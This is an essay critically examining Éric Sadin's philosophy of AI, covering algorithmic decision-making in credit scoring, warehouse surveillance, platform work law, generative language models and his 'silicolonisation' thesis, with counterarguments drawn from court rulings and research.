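The metaphor of the invisible hand captures how such a system can coordinate people who never meet or agree on anything. But Smith's baker sees the price and decides for himself how to respond, whereas a ride-hailing company owns its system, sets the fare, chooses the driver and can change the rules overnight. This control fits Sadin's view that private interests direct the process, but it makes "invisible" misleading, because people can name the company and ask it to explain itself.

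### The algorithmic Leviathan

Sadin takes his political image from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them would live in a war of all against all. To escape it, they agree to obey a sovereign who keeps the peace by force. In Sadin's reading, which Sutherland translates and discusses, people gave up the monopoly of violence so that they could live in safety. Under the new arrangement, they are expected to give up their monopoly over rationality in return for a promise that everything will keep improving, though the arrangement's real aims are "profitable and utilitarian". Sadin calls the result an algorithmic Leviathan and likens it to a clockwork society in which every part connects with every other and the whole runs smoothly.

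Hobbes's sovereign inspires fear. Pizarro Contreras notes that Sadin's Leviathan takes friendlier forms, such as smart cities, streaming services and assistants like Alexa, but can still coerce. The image suits Sadin's view that AI has become a way of organising common affairs, with something like the force of a constitution, although no assembly voted for it.

The contrast with Hobbes is too neat, because his social contract also had people surrender some of their judgment to a public authority. He thought that when two people disagree about what reason requires and neither will yield, they must accept an arbitrator's reasoning or come to blows. In public matters the sovereign is that arbitrator, and he even decides which doctrines people may teach. Sadin's version differs because the arbitrator is a commercial product and its rulings extend to everyday choices such as what to eat.

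Sadin also wavers about consent. He writes that the new order demands that we *cede* our reasoning, which suggests an agreement. But he also writes that these mechanisms received their power to decide without our consent. Each claim can be true of different people. The user of a diet app has agreed to something, at least by installing it. The loan applicant has agreed to very little, since every bank in town may use the same credit agency. The warehouse worker agreed to a job, perhaps before the headsets arrived.

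### When advice acquires a price

The incentive level is the weakest part of Sadin's scheme, because people ignore much of the advice machines give them. In a trial that John Jakicic and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published in 2016, about 470 overweight young adults followed a weight-loss programme for two years. After six months, half received a wearable device that tracked their activity and gave them feedback, while the others recorded their own exercise and diet on a website. The group without the device lost an average of 5.9 kilograms, and the group with it lost 3.5. Devices have improved since, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that well-timed prompts take over a person's conduct.

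Díaz Rodríguez mentions other examples from the 2018 book, including systems that tell people what to cook, or analyse their urine in the morning and advise them if something is wrong. Most of us would be glad of a warning about kidney disease. A person who receives one will probably see a doctor, which does not mean giving up any judgment.

The advice becomes more forceful when another party attaches consequences to it. In 2018 the American insurer John Hancock announced that it would add a fitness programme to all its life insurance policies. Customers could earn discounts and gift cards by meeting exercise targets, which they could record with a wearable device. They did not have to take part to keep their cover. But a customer who ignores the app's suggestion to go for a walk may now pay more than a neighbour who follows it, even if the message is the same as before and the health prediction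 behind it is no more accurate.

### A credit score as a decision

European judges have examined the prescriptive level in a case about credit scoring. A lender in Germany refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

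This defence relied on the wording of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which protects people from decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may take such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then the person needs safeguards, which normally include the right to bring in a human, give their own view and contest the result. SCHUFA could say that it had only produced an automated score and had taken no decision, and the lender could say that its decision was not solely automated because an employee had been involved. The applicant might then have no protection against either.

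The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. The Court of Justice reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and that the lender would be unable to explain a score another company had produced.

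This ruling gives Sadin's notion of a prescriptive system a fairly exact meaning. Whether a score is a decision or mere information depends on whether the bank routinely follows it or weighs it against other evidence. A clerk may privately think the score is nonsense and still refuse the loan, perhaps because he would have to answer for a default if he approved it. Sadin's account leaves out this clerk, since it has people obeying the score because they accept it as the truth. The court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision, so national judges still have to find out how often, and why, a bank departs from it.

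The same court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22, involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month based on an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The agency could instead explain how much a change in the data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

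An explanation of this kind gives the customer something to dispute. Suppose, to invent an example, the agency tells her that she would have passed if she had not moved house twice in three years. She can reply that the agency has confused her with somebody else, that she moved because her employer did, or that moving house has nothing to do with paying a phone bill. Sadin fears that automated verdicts leave people nothing to say in reply, but here the law requires the company to give her grounds for a reply. The remedy is slow, because she has to ask for the explanation and the company may resist, and she has no phone contract in the meantime.

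When Carmona asked whether companies, states and algorithms should have the same standing before the law, Sadin answered that it was naive to expect regulation to act as a counterweight. He thinks liberal democracies write their laws to support the data economy. Díaz Rodríguez complains that Sadin scorns the new data protection law without examining its ethical and political foundations. The two rulings support this complaint, since both apply the GDPR to the practice Sadin uses as his example.

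He can point to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed text replaces people's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which a company may take one. It would also let a company treat an automated decision, such as a lender's refusal of a loan, as necessary for a contract even when a human could have taken it. The three permitted grounds and the right to contest the result would remain. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change can become law.

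### The voice in the headset

The best evidence for the coercive level comes from warehouses. The French sociologist David Gaborieau worked as an order picker in supermarket chains' warehouses, and in 2012 published a study of what happened when employers introduced voice-directed picking. The picker wears a headset and a microphone. A synthetic voice announces an aisle and a location. He goes there, reads out a code to confirm the location, and hears how many boxes to take. After he confirms that he has them, the voice announces the next location.

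A picker with a paper list could read the whole order first and plan how to stack the pallet, with the heavy boxes at the bottom, but the headset gives him only one item at a time. The system also logs his confirmations, so managers have a continuous record of his pace. Workers spoke of turning into robots. Hardly any of this depends on machine learning. The software needs a list of orders, a map of the shelves and a way to recognise a few spoken words.

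Even here, the instructions are incomplete, because the voice specifies which boxes to collect but not how to build a pallet that will not collapse in the lorry. Christophe Dejours, a French psychiatrist who studies work, generalises this point in LCI Education's *Le travail c’est de l’activité de l’inventivité et de la coopération*. He says people never do exactly what their instructions prescribe, because a system breaks down if everybody follows orders to the letter. Workers can use this against management in a work-to-rule, when they do precisely what they have been asked and everything stops. A coercive system therefore depends on the intelligence it appears to make unnecessary. Sadin might have used this against the companies that advertise such systems, but it also limits his claim that the systems reduce workers to bodies that respond to signals.

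Amazon's French warehouses show what management can do with the data. Workers there use a scanner each time they store, pick or pack an item. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique 32 million euros, largely because of three measurements. One flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded when a scanner was idle for ten minutes or more, and when work was interrupted for between one and ten minutes. The CNIL accepted that a company handling so many parcels needs some real-time information about its staff, but it considered these measurements so precise that workers might have to justify every short pause. It also objected that Amazon kept detailed performance data on each worker for 31 days. Amazon rejected the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest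 administrative court.

The scanner did not order warehouse workers to hurry, and the first measurement discouraged haste. Workers felt pressure because they knew a supervisor could see the figures and ask about them. This is traditional surveillance, and it counts against Sadin's impatience with people who worry about personal data. The record of past movements makes the next instruction hard to refuse, and a privacy regulator was able to intervene because that record is personal data.

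### Who gives the order?

Employers dictated workers' movements long before they had computers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Taylor described how he raised the output of a labourer who loaded iron at a steelworks. A man with a watch stood beside the labourer and told him when to lift, walk and rest. The labourer agreed to obey without arguing, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. He moved 47 tons of iron a day, up from the usual 12. Taylor's system required managers to collect workers' knowledge of the job, find the most efficient method, and give it to the workers as instructions.

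The sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell therefore speaks of an "augmented Taylorism" in a 2025 book of that name. In *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a review of the book, Jarrige (2025) summarises its argument that AI divides work into even smaller pieces, but that people do not have to accept this and that it calls for new forms of resistance. On this account, the headset now passes on the employer's instructions, as the man with the watch once did.

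At Sadin's coercive level, the software's instructions most plausibly get their force from the employer. A warehouse picker who takes off the headset disobeys his employer, who can discipline or dismiss him. People who don't work for the firm would have no reason to obey the same voice. But the software lets one firm give thousands of people separate instructions every few seconds, which no number of foremen could do, and there is no foreman present for a tired worker to negotiate with. A supervisor can also say that the system sets the pace, as though he had no part in it. Sadin's language, in which technologies dictate and people submit, makes that excuse easier.

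For a loan, the order comes instead from the bank. SCHUFA produces the score, but the bank decides how low a score it will accept. The clerk applies the bank's policy and may lack the authority to do anything else. For the fitness app with a discount attached, any obligation comes from the insurer's pricing. In each of these cases the software makes a finding, and an organisation with some power over the person turns it into an order through a contract, a price or an internal rule. Sadin attributes a "power of injunction" to the system, but that power mostly belongs to the organisation using it.

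EU law has begun to allow an algorithm's instructions to serve as evidence that a platform is an employer. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and food couriers. Many platforms have claimed that these workers are self-employed and that an app merely connects them with customers. Under the directive, the law presumes that workers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

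The directive also regulates the instructions themselves. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not process data about workers' emotional states. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and have a person review it. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them. These rules apply only to platforms, so they do not protect an ordinary supermarket warehouse employee who takes instructions through a headset, although the voice directs him at least as closely as an app directs a courier.

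### Differences of kind

An obvious objection to Sadin's scale is that its levels differ in kind. A person can ignore a suggestion but faces a penalty for ignoring an order, and a loan applicant has nothing to obey or disobey. Putting all three on one scale makes a recipe app seem like a first step towards forced labour. In his review of the 2018 book, Ramírez Figueroa raises a related doubt about whether the loss of judgment that Sadin describes is always bad. He writes that help with decisions may well be welcome, whereas controlling or replacing human beings seems not to be.

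Sadin has an answer, at least for the middle of the scale. He dismisses as a fable companies' claim that humans and machines complement each other. In the interview with Franc-Maçonnerie Magazine, he argued that the more automated expertise improves, the more it will marginalize human assessment. He had made the same charge in his book on Silicon Valley, where he quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, as saying that people and machines are most effective when they work together, and accuses him of feigning good faith. Sadin thinks the partnership will lead to replacement, because a bank that trusts its software will see less and less reason to pay somebody to check it.

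This is a reasonable prediction about loans and job applications. Each time the software outperforms the clerks, a clerk has a harder time defending a departure from its verdict, and the bank has a harder time justifying his salary. The bank may keep him for legal reasons, since his signature allows it to say that the decision was not solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling is partly a response to such arrangements.

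The argument does not extend to the rest of the scale. A diet app that gave perfect advice still could not make anyone follow it. At the other end, a warehouse picker who knows a quicker route than the one he hears in his headset still has to take the headset's route if his employer insists, so the headset's force does not come from expertise. Better software can turn advice into a verdict where an organisation has already given it a role in decisions, but advice becomes an order only when someone gains the power to penalise people for refusing it.

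Even at the prescriptive level, better systems don't have to push people aside. A bank can spend what it saves on routine applications on experienced staff who examine the doubtful ones and can overrule the score. Another bank could use an equally accurate score but cut its staff and give those who remain two minutes for each file. Sadin expects competition to push banks towards the cheaper arrangement. He may be right, but then the pressure on human judgment comes as much from the cost of employing people as from the authority of the machine.

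## When machines produce language as well as verdicts

A bank that relied on a credit score still needed someone to write to the applicant. Since the end of 2022, software has been able to write the letter as well, and Sadin has devoted much of two books to this change. He told Sarchman (2024), who interviewed him for the Argentine magazine *Ñ*, that he had meant the first book, *La Vie spectrale*, to describe the move of daily life onto screens during the Covid-19 lockdowns and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, an immersive virtual world. ChatGPT appeared while he was writing, and he had to rework the book. By May 2023 he was warning a full hall at the Buenos Aires book fair about the risks of giving up control of our language (Página/12, 2023).

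In *La vida espectral*, the Spanish edition of the book, Sadin (2024) still treats the presentation of the iPhone by Steve Jobs on 9 January 2007 as the great turning point, because the phone's applications could tell people at any moment what to do next. He calls this constant guidance "algorithmic Shintoism", after the Japanese religion in which spirits watch over the living. Generative AI complicates this account, because its users give the orders. Ramos Castro (2024), in *Éric Sadin, La vida espectral*, explains what Sadin calls "generalised promptism". People who spend their days typing instructions, or prompts, into ChatGPT come to see human problems as ones that a set of instructions can solve, and begin to treat one another in the same way.

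### The turn of 30 November 2022

In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, Sadin treats the launch of ChatGPT as a threshold in human history. He told Perfil that he slept badly that night, which is unusual for him. In his account, tools and machines first extended the body, letting people travel faster or lift heavier loads, and this did not in itself deny anything about what we are. Computers later took over cognitive tasks, such as assessing a situation. Generative AI now takes over tasks that had always called on our intellectual and creative faculties. Sadin considers the ability to speak in one's own name the most important of these faculties, because he thinks thought and freedom depend on it.

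The line between "cognitive" and "intellectual" is hard to draw. A clerk who assessed a loan application was using his intellect, and in 2018 Sadin himself treated judgment as the faculty under threat. *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, Sébastien Navarro's review of the new book in À contretemps, recalls that Sadin denied at the time that AI was an "anthropological rupture" and accused it of bringing about the end of politics. He now thinks AI is redefining the human being.

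A clearer difference is who hands over the task. Banks and employers bought the earlier systems and used them on other people, whereas hundreds of millions of individuals chose to use ChatGPT themselves. No employer or insurer turned its answers into orders. Sadin therefore needs another explanation for people's deference, and he blames utilitarianism. He thinks the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which judges actions by the benefit they bring to the greatest number, gradually became a general passion for whatever is practical. This is unfair to Mill, who ranked intellectual pleasures above those of comfort and thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

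Sadin also believes that people never recover a faculty they have given up, except at the margins and by fierce determination, and he says that history repeatedly confirms this. The revival of Hebrew took fierce determination, as he would expect, but it was not marginal. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years and is now the mother tongue of millions.

Sadin is most worried about children. He told Libération (2025) that crowds of pupils had given up writing, which helps to form thought, and that their teachers no longer understood what they were there to do. In *La Nación* in November 2026, Fernández Irusta quoted his attack on adults who abandon their children to generative AI. Besonías (2026), in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, draws on his own teaching to reply that teenagers are selective rather than stupid. He writes that a pupil who was staring blankly at a phone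 a few hours earlier can work perfectly well with some motivation and a teacher's guidance. Both men offer only impressions, and studies of chatbot users are a better guide.

### A language of death

Sadin calls the output of these systems "thanatologos", from the Greek *thanatos* (death) and *logos* (speech). The term concerns the quality of machine speech, whereas his earlier term, "techno-logos", concerned its authority. He told Perfil that such language is necrotic, standardised and mathematical, without any breath of life.

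Sadin bases his argument on a contrast between correlation and association. He told Libération that after each word, the machine selects the word that has most often followed it in the past. It therefore tends to express what has already happened, and reproduces more than it creates. He gave Sarchman the example of WhatsApp, which offers "evening" or "afternoon" to someone who has typed "I'll see you this". People, he argues, connect thoughts by association, each in a different way, and don't know what they will say next. He concludes that our relation to language is "indeterminist", and that this gives us our freedom in using it.

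That example gives a fair idea of the principle, but ChatGPT works in a more complicated way. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then adjust these numbers in light of the surrounding text, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". From the result, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

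*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only "evening", "afternoon" and "week" can follow "I'll see you this", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "evening" to 87 per cent, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 51. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

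Sadin's description fits a much simpler program that looks up which word most often followed the last. A language model takes account of the whole conversation so far, and it could not look up the next word because most passages of even twenty words have never occurred before. Developers also train models a second time by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a test, such as correct solutions to arithmetic problems. This can make an unusual answer more likely than a common one. But Sadin is right that the models learn from what people have already written, and a low temperature favours more likely words.

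The human side of his contrast is weaker. I may not know how my sentence will end, but something may still determine its ending. Nobody knows in advance which token the software will draw, either. Much human language is also ready-made, as in letters of condolence. Sadin partly admitted this when he told Sarchman that a writer starts from shared grammar and symbols and turns the probable into something indeterminate, and that speaking and writing today *should* be acts of creation.

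This makes the contrast more an ideal than a description, and it is a decent ideal. A grieving friend wants to hear from you, even if a chatbot would have chosen better words. Hartwig Acosta (2024), in *Sadin, Éric. (2024). La vida espectral*, quotes Sadin ranking language, "the one in which we want to speak in our own name", with ecology among the great moral and political challenges of the time.

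### The test of new proofs

In 2026 AI systems answered a great many questions that nobody had answered before, which is evidence against the view that they mostly restate what already exists. One of these questions was how quickly matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps for two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. As Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that lowers the exponent to 2.25, and in November a proof that no method can do better.

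A system that repeated the most common opinion would have answered 2. There were other successes too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

Sadin could reply that such proofs recombine techniques that people invented. Many probably do, but so do most human proofs. If recombination counts as restating the past, then human association restates it too, and his contrast no longer holds. Software trained on old texts can produce something new because a model can write many attempts at a proof and discard those that fail, and whether a step is valid does not depend on how often anyone has written it before.

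Some scientists have made a more careful version of his claim. In a *Nature* comment quoted in De Cuypere's *Remembering Umberto Eco* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus write that language models can reproduce patterns from existing data and "close variations thereof", but that this does not mean the models think as humans do. The new proofs are hard to describe as close variations, since they include answers that specialists had failed to find for decades. But they do not undermine the point about thinking, because we cannot infer from a correct proof what kind of process produced it.

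Sadin's fear that people will lose their abilities also still applies, and the proofs make it more pressing. If machines could write only clichés, ambitious people would still have good reason to write and think for themselves. But it is harder to spend ten years learning to do something that a machine already does better. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, expressed a related worry in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

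His complaint about standardised language is also more plausible for everyday prose than for mathematics. A proof can be checked for validity, but there is no comparable test for a birthday speech. A model that has learned to write what most people like may well produce much the same speech for everyone.

### Linguistic capitalism

Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, wrote about "linguistic capitalism" more than a decade before *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*. In *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation*, he argued that Google earned 50 billion dollars in 2012 by selling words. One algorithm made its search engine popular by matching web pages to the words people typed. Another made it rich by pricing those words through automatic auctions in which advertisers bid against one another. Kaplan concluded that Google depended more on how people express themselves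 than on their attention. It therefore mattered that Google's software also came between people and the texts they wrote, for instance by suggesting how to complete a search.

Sadin uses the phrase for a different business, which he told Libération has two aims. Companies want to sell subscriptions to machines that speak in our place. They also want a close and continuous bond between each user and an assistant that learns from his writing which words will move him, mainly so that he will buy things. Unlike users in Kaplan's market, whose words the company sells to advertisers, these users pay for words the company supplies, first through the subscription and perhaps again through the purchases the assistant encourages.

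Kaplan's claim is easier to check because the words have prices. For Sadin's second aim, one would need to show that a company tunes its assistant's answers to increase sales, not just that it places advertisements beside them. A company that relies on subscriptions has some reason not to tune answers this way, since customers may leave if they notice. Companies certainly face the temptation, but Sadin speaks as if all of them were already doing it.

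The phrase is also one of many such labels in Sadin's work. Ramos Castro complains that in *La Vie spectrale* Sadin writes of a capitalism of "devouring", a capitalism of the "fixation of bodies" and a capitalism of "hyperpersonalisation", without making clear whether these are different things or variations of one.

### Indistinction, anhumanity and total power

Generative AI produces images as well as text, and Sadin expects that people will soon be unable to tell where an image comes from or what kind of image it is. He calls this "generalised indistinction". He told Libération that a society needs common reference points and principles, or its members stop understanding one another and become more violent. One of his examples is a video showing Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu enjoying themselves in a Gaza rebuilt as a seaside resort. Sadin argues that the video made a fantasy look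 like something that might be done, even though few people can have taken it for news footage.

Sadin tends to confuse the origin of an image with its truth. An AI-generated diagram of the heart may be accurate, and a genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead people badly enough to start a riot. When Sarchman reminded him that news organisations had refused to distribute a doctored picture of Kate Middleton, he answered that what mattered was that people were discussing it at all, and that within two years anyone who saw a photograph would be asked whether they believed it. By this reasoning, any fake supports his case, whether or not someone detects it. He may be right that suspicion will grow, but suspicious people still want to know which pictures are real.

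"Anhumanity" is Sadin's word for a period in which human beings intervene less and less in events. The prefix means "without", as in "anaemia", so the word refers to the absence of humans, not to cruelty. He imagines humanoid robots doing household tasks and software taking over office work, with no new sector to employ the people it displaces. He overstated the second point when he told Libération that more than 70 per cent of the world's jobs are in services, since the figure is closer to half. He had earlier told Sarchman, more accurately, that services account for over two thirds of jobs in industrialised countries.

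Sadin sees a coalition of interests behind this condition. Technology companies want profits, and politicians see digital innovation as the future of capitalism. Businesses and public institutions want lower costs, and billions of individuals want an easier life and constant distraction. He does not think a few tycoons are imposing the condition by force, and he dismisses the fashionable term "technofascism" as simplistic.

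This sober analysis contrasts oddly with the most extravagant of his new terms, "total power". In the passage À contretemps quotes, Sadin foresees an "omniscient force" that people will have let in everywhere and that will inspire their acts, thoughts, words and relationships. He asks for the name to be written in capitals and says the power belongs to no order known until now, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence for or against it. A coalition has members who can quarrel or leave. Rival companies sell models that give conflicting answers, and a user who dislikes one can try another. Navarro wonders whether "total power" might be Ellul's *technique* at full maturity, in which case it would not be new.

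### The chatbot as oracle

Sadin still holds his 2018 theory that AI systems have acquired the authority to state the truth, although his new books seem to contradict his old ones. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, in another passage quoted by À contretemps, he writes that true and false will become "obsolete" and give way to an atmosphere of fantasy. But in November 2026 he told Perfil that when a system tells us what to do, its word acquires the value of a truth that prescribes how to act.

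Sadin is discussing different things, which removes part of the conflict. The passage on fantasy concerns images, which pass from person to person, often with nobody to vouch for them, while the remark to Perfil concerns advice, which someone has usually asked for because he has a decision to make. The first can also lead to the second, since a person who no longer trusts what he sees online may ask a machine what to believe. Users of the social network X already ask its chatbot, Grok, whether posts are true, which fits Sadin's description of chatbots as "artificial oracles".

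Philosophers of language have asked whether such an oracle can state a truth at all. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue that judging something to be true requires evidence about the world as well as preferences and beliefs of one's own. They hold that GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, have neither and so can only mimic such a judgment. Compagno (2025), in the *Semiotica* article *La notion de vérité à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle*, draws on the Italian semiotician Umberto Eco to reach a similar position on machine-generated sentences. Compagno recommends "humility" towards these machines instead of the usual demand that they be explainable.

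If they are right, a chatbot's answer can have aletheic power without anyone having judged it to be true, because that power depends only on the standing people give the answer. That would remove the contradiction. The oracle at Delphi had this kind of standing. In Herodotus, King Croesus asked it whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. When he complained, the priestess told him he should have asked which empire was meant. Similarly, users who get a bad answer from a chatbot are often told that they wrote a bad prompt.

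But these arguments show less than they seem to, because something without beliefs can still be wrong, as a thermometer is when it gives a wrong reading. If a chatbot tells me that the pharmacy closes at six and it closes at five, the sentence is false in the ordinary sense. There may, however, be no speaker who believes the sentence and can answer for it. The claim that the models have no contact with reality is also outdated, since many can now examine a photograph or look up the pharmacy's opening hours.

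The comparison with an oracle therefore explains how people could defer to machines while losing confidence in everything else they read and see. It does not support the idea that true and false will become obsolete. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe to eat cares whether the answer is true. Sadin's remark to Libération about common points of reference is more convincing. A credit agency's score is the same for every bank that requests it on the same day. A chatbot may give two neighbours different answers to the same question, because they worded it differently or because the software chooses its words partly at random. Each may be satisfied with the answer, and neither will know that the other's was different.

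## Silicon Valley as a colonising project and a denial of the human

Sadin blames the industry that builds these systems, most fully in *La silicolonisation du monde* (2016). According to the publisher's summary, Silicon Valley has become a spirit as well as a place, and "missionaries" in industry, universities and think tanks are helping it to colonise the world. Sadin uses "silicolonisation", a blend of "silicon" and "colonisation", to mean the worldwide adoption of Silicon Valley's economic model and view of life, often at the invitation of those who adopt it. In the economic model, start-ups gather data about some part of life and find a way to make money from them. The view of life is that technology can fix whatever is wrong, including what is wrong with people. Sadin calls the economic side "technoliberalism" and the view of people "radical antihumanism".

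### From the Summer of Love to the smartphone

Pizarro Contreras summarises the stages of the book's history of Silicon Valley, which starts in 1960s San Francisco, where disgust with the Vietnam War and conventional American life led young people to try new ways of living. For Sadin, this movement peaked in the Summer of Love of 1967. Meanwhile, from 1963, Clark Kerr, president of the University of California, promoted the "multiversity", which would train skilled staff for the military and its suppliers and build a "knowledge industry". By 1970, quarrels and fatigue had worn the counterculture down, and a fatal stabbing at a Rolling Stones concert at Altamont had damaged its reputation for gentleness.

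The hope of liberation then moved from communes to computers. An easy-to-use personal computer might make people freer without their changing society first. Sadin's landmark is Apple's Macintosh of 1984, which sold poorly at first. The "net economy" of the 1990s followed, and then a "knowledge economy", in which managers loosened their firms' structure to draw on employees' ideas. The results disappointed them, and nobody agreed on what the term meant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government's demand for security encouraged data collection on a huge scale, with Google at the centre. The smartphone of 2007 completed the process by letting companies offer each person something at any moment.

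Historians dispute the first stage. In *La Contre-révolution californienne*, Laurent argues that even Silicon Valley's sharpest critics have accepted its own legend of hippies and dishevelled students, and that the industry came from a very different California around Stanford University. Lockheed, which made missiles, was the valley's largest employer in the 1960s, and the armed forces and the space programme bought most of the first microchips. Sadin mentions the valley's military past, but Pizarro Contreras's summary suggests that he gives the counterculture a larger role.

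The American historian Fred Turner makes a more precise case for the counterculture's influence. He explains in *Les larmes amères de la Silicon Valley* that the "New Communalists" wanted to get rid of bureaucracy, law and the state. A shared "consciousness" would replace them and let citizens pursue the common good without having to debate it. The New Communalists meant to create this consciousness with loud amplifiers and LSD. Turner thinks the ideology still pervades Silicon Valley, even if visitors do not notice it.

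His argument helps Sadin more than the story of the hippie who became a chief executive does. Negro (2019), reviewing the Spanish edition, *La silicolonización del mundo*, quotes Sadin's description of a politics that "seeks to free itself from the political", where "the political" means people's ability to decide things together while disagreeing. People who want a commune with no need of debate share this wish with people who want a city to leave its decisions to software, and an engineer can hold it without ever having lived in a commune.

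The account of the stage after 2001 needs more correction. Google began selling advertisements beside its search results in 2000, so it already had a commercial reason to study its users. Advertising paid for collecting the data that the state later used. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government, obtained users' data from Google under legal orders and also tapped the links between Google's data centres without telling the company.

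### An invited coloniser

Sadin admits that "colonisation" does not fit in its usual sense. In *World Siliconization*, an extract from the book, he writes that colonisers used to seize territory by force and exploit its resources and people. They met fierce resistance or self-interested cooperation. Countries now adopt Silicon Valley's model voluntarily, because they regard it as the measure of a healthy economy. He calls this a "self-colonizing" impulse.

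Sadin thinks two groups drive Silicon Valley's colonising project. The first is preachers, such as management theorists, economists and TED speakers, who spread what he calls the "silicon bible". The second, which he considers more important, is the political class. He says elected leaders are themselves bringing Silicon Valley's spirit into the public sector. He quotes Paul-François Fournier of Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, as saying: "It is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does." Bpifrance had 600 million euros for start-ups when the state created it in 2012. Sadin says the common complaint that politicians do not understand technology and lag behind it takes for granted that the industry is right.

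Sadin writes that since the mid-2000s governments have built imitation valleys on five continents, with industrial parks and "incubators" for start-ups. They usually work in partnership with companies, and universities and elite schools also take part. France awards its own label, "La French Tech". D'Addario reports that Sadin later warned of a "platform state", which would withdraw from public life and leave it to run like a processor, and that he saw Emmanuel Macron's wish for a nation that thinks like a start-up as the nearest example. The "agentic state" planned by the Argentine president Javier Milei may be a recent case. According to Perfil, Sadin's answer to it is the Argentines' passion for other people, which he considers their greatest quality.

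Colonisation may be the right word even when a government invited the outsiders in. In the 1860s the ruler of Egypt, Ismail, invited European engineers and rebuilt part of Cairo in imitation of Paris, using loans from European banks. When he could not repay them, British and French officials took control of Egypt's finances, and in 1882 British troops occupied the country. Sadin therefore contrasts conquest and invitation too sharply, and it is more useful to ask whether a country can later reverse its decision.

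France could easily abolish the French Tech label, but its dependence on Microsoft has been harder to end. In 2019 it chose the company to host its national platform for health research data. The following year the health minister promised to move the data within two years, but the government was still looking for a new host in 2025. This kind of dependence is easier to establish than the triumph of Silicon Valley's spirit, and Sadin's case would be stronger if he had written more about contracts and less about rhetoric.

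The term "self-colonisation" also obscures the difference between the ministers who invite companies in and the workers who have to wear headsets in those companies' warehouses. Sadin writes that the process takes away a society's power to deliberate about its future and each person's independent judgment. He cites Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who wrote about the mental disorders that colonial rule produced in Algeria. But Fanon's patients had not helped French settlers establish themselves, and Sadin makes the comparison worse by diagnosing a new mental illness called "psycho-siliconism".

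### Data colonialism

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the colonial frame differently. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they use "data colonialism" to mean an order in which companies appropriate human life so that they can continuously extract data from it for profit. They mean the term literally. They concede that historical colonialism was far more violent, but argue that it had the same function, which was to take resources on a scale that changed the world economy. Companies now treat the traces of daily life as European empires treated land, as though they were there for anyone to take. Couldry and Mejias also compare online terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. Users who click "I agree" below forty pages of terms are in a similar but milder position.

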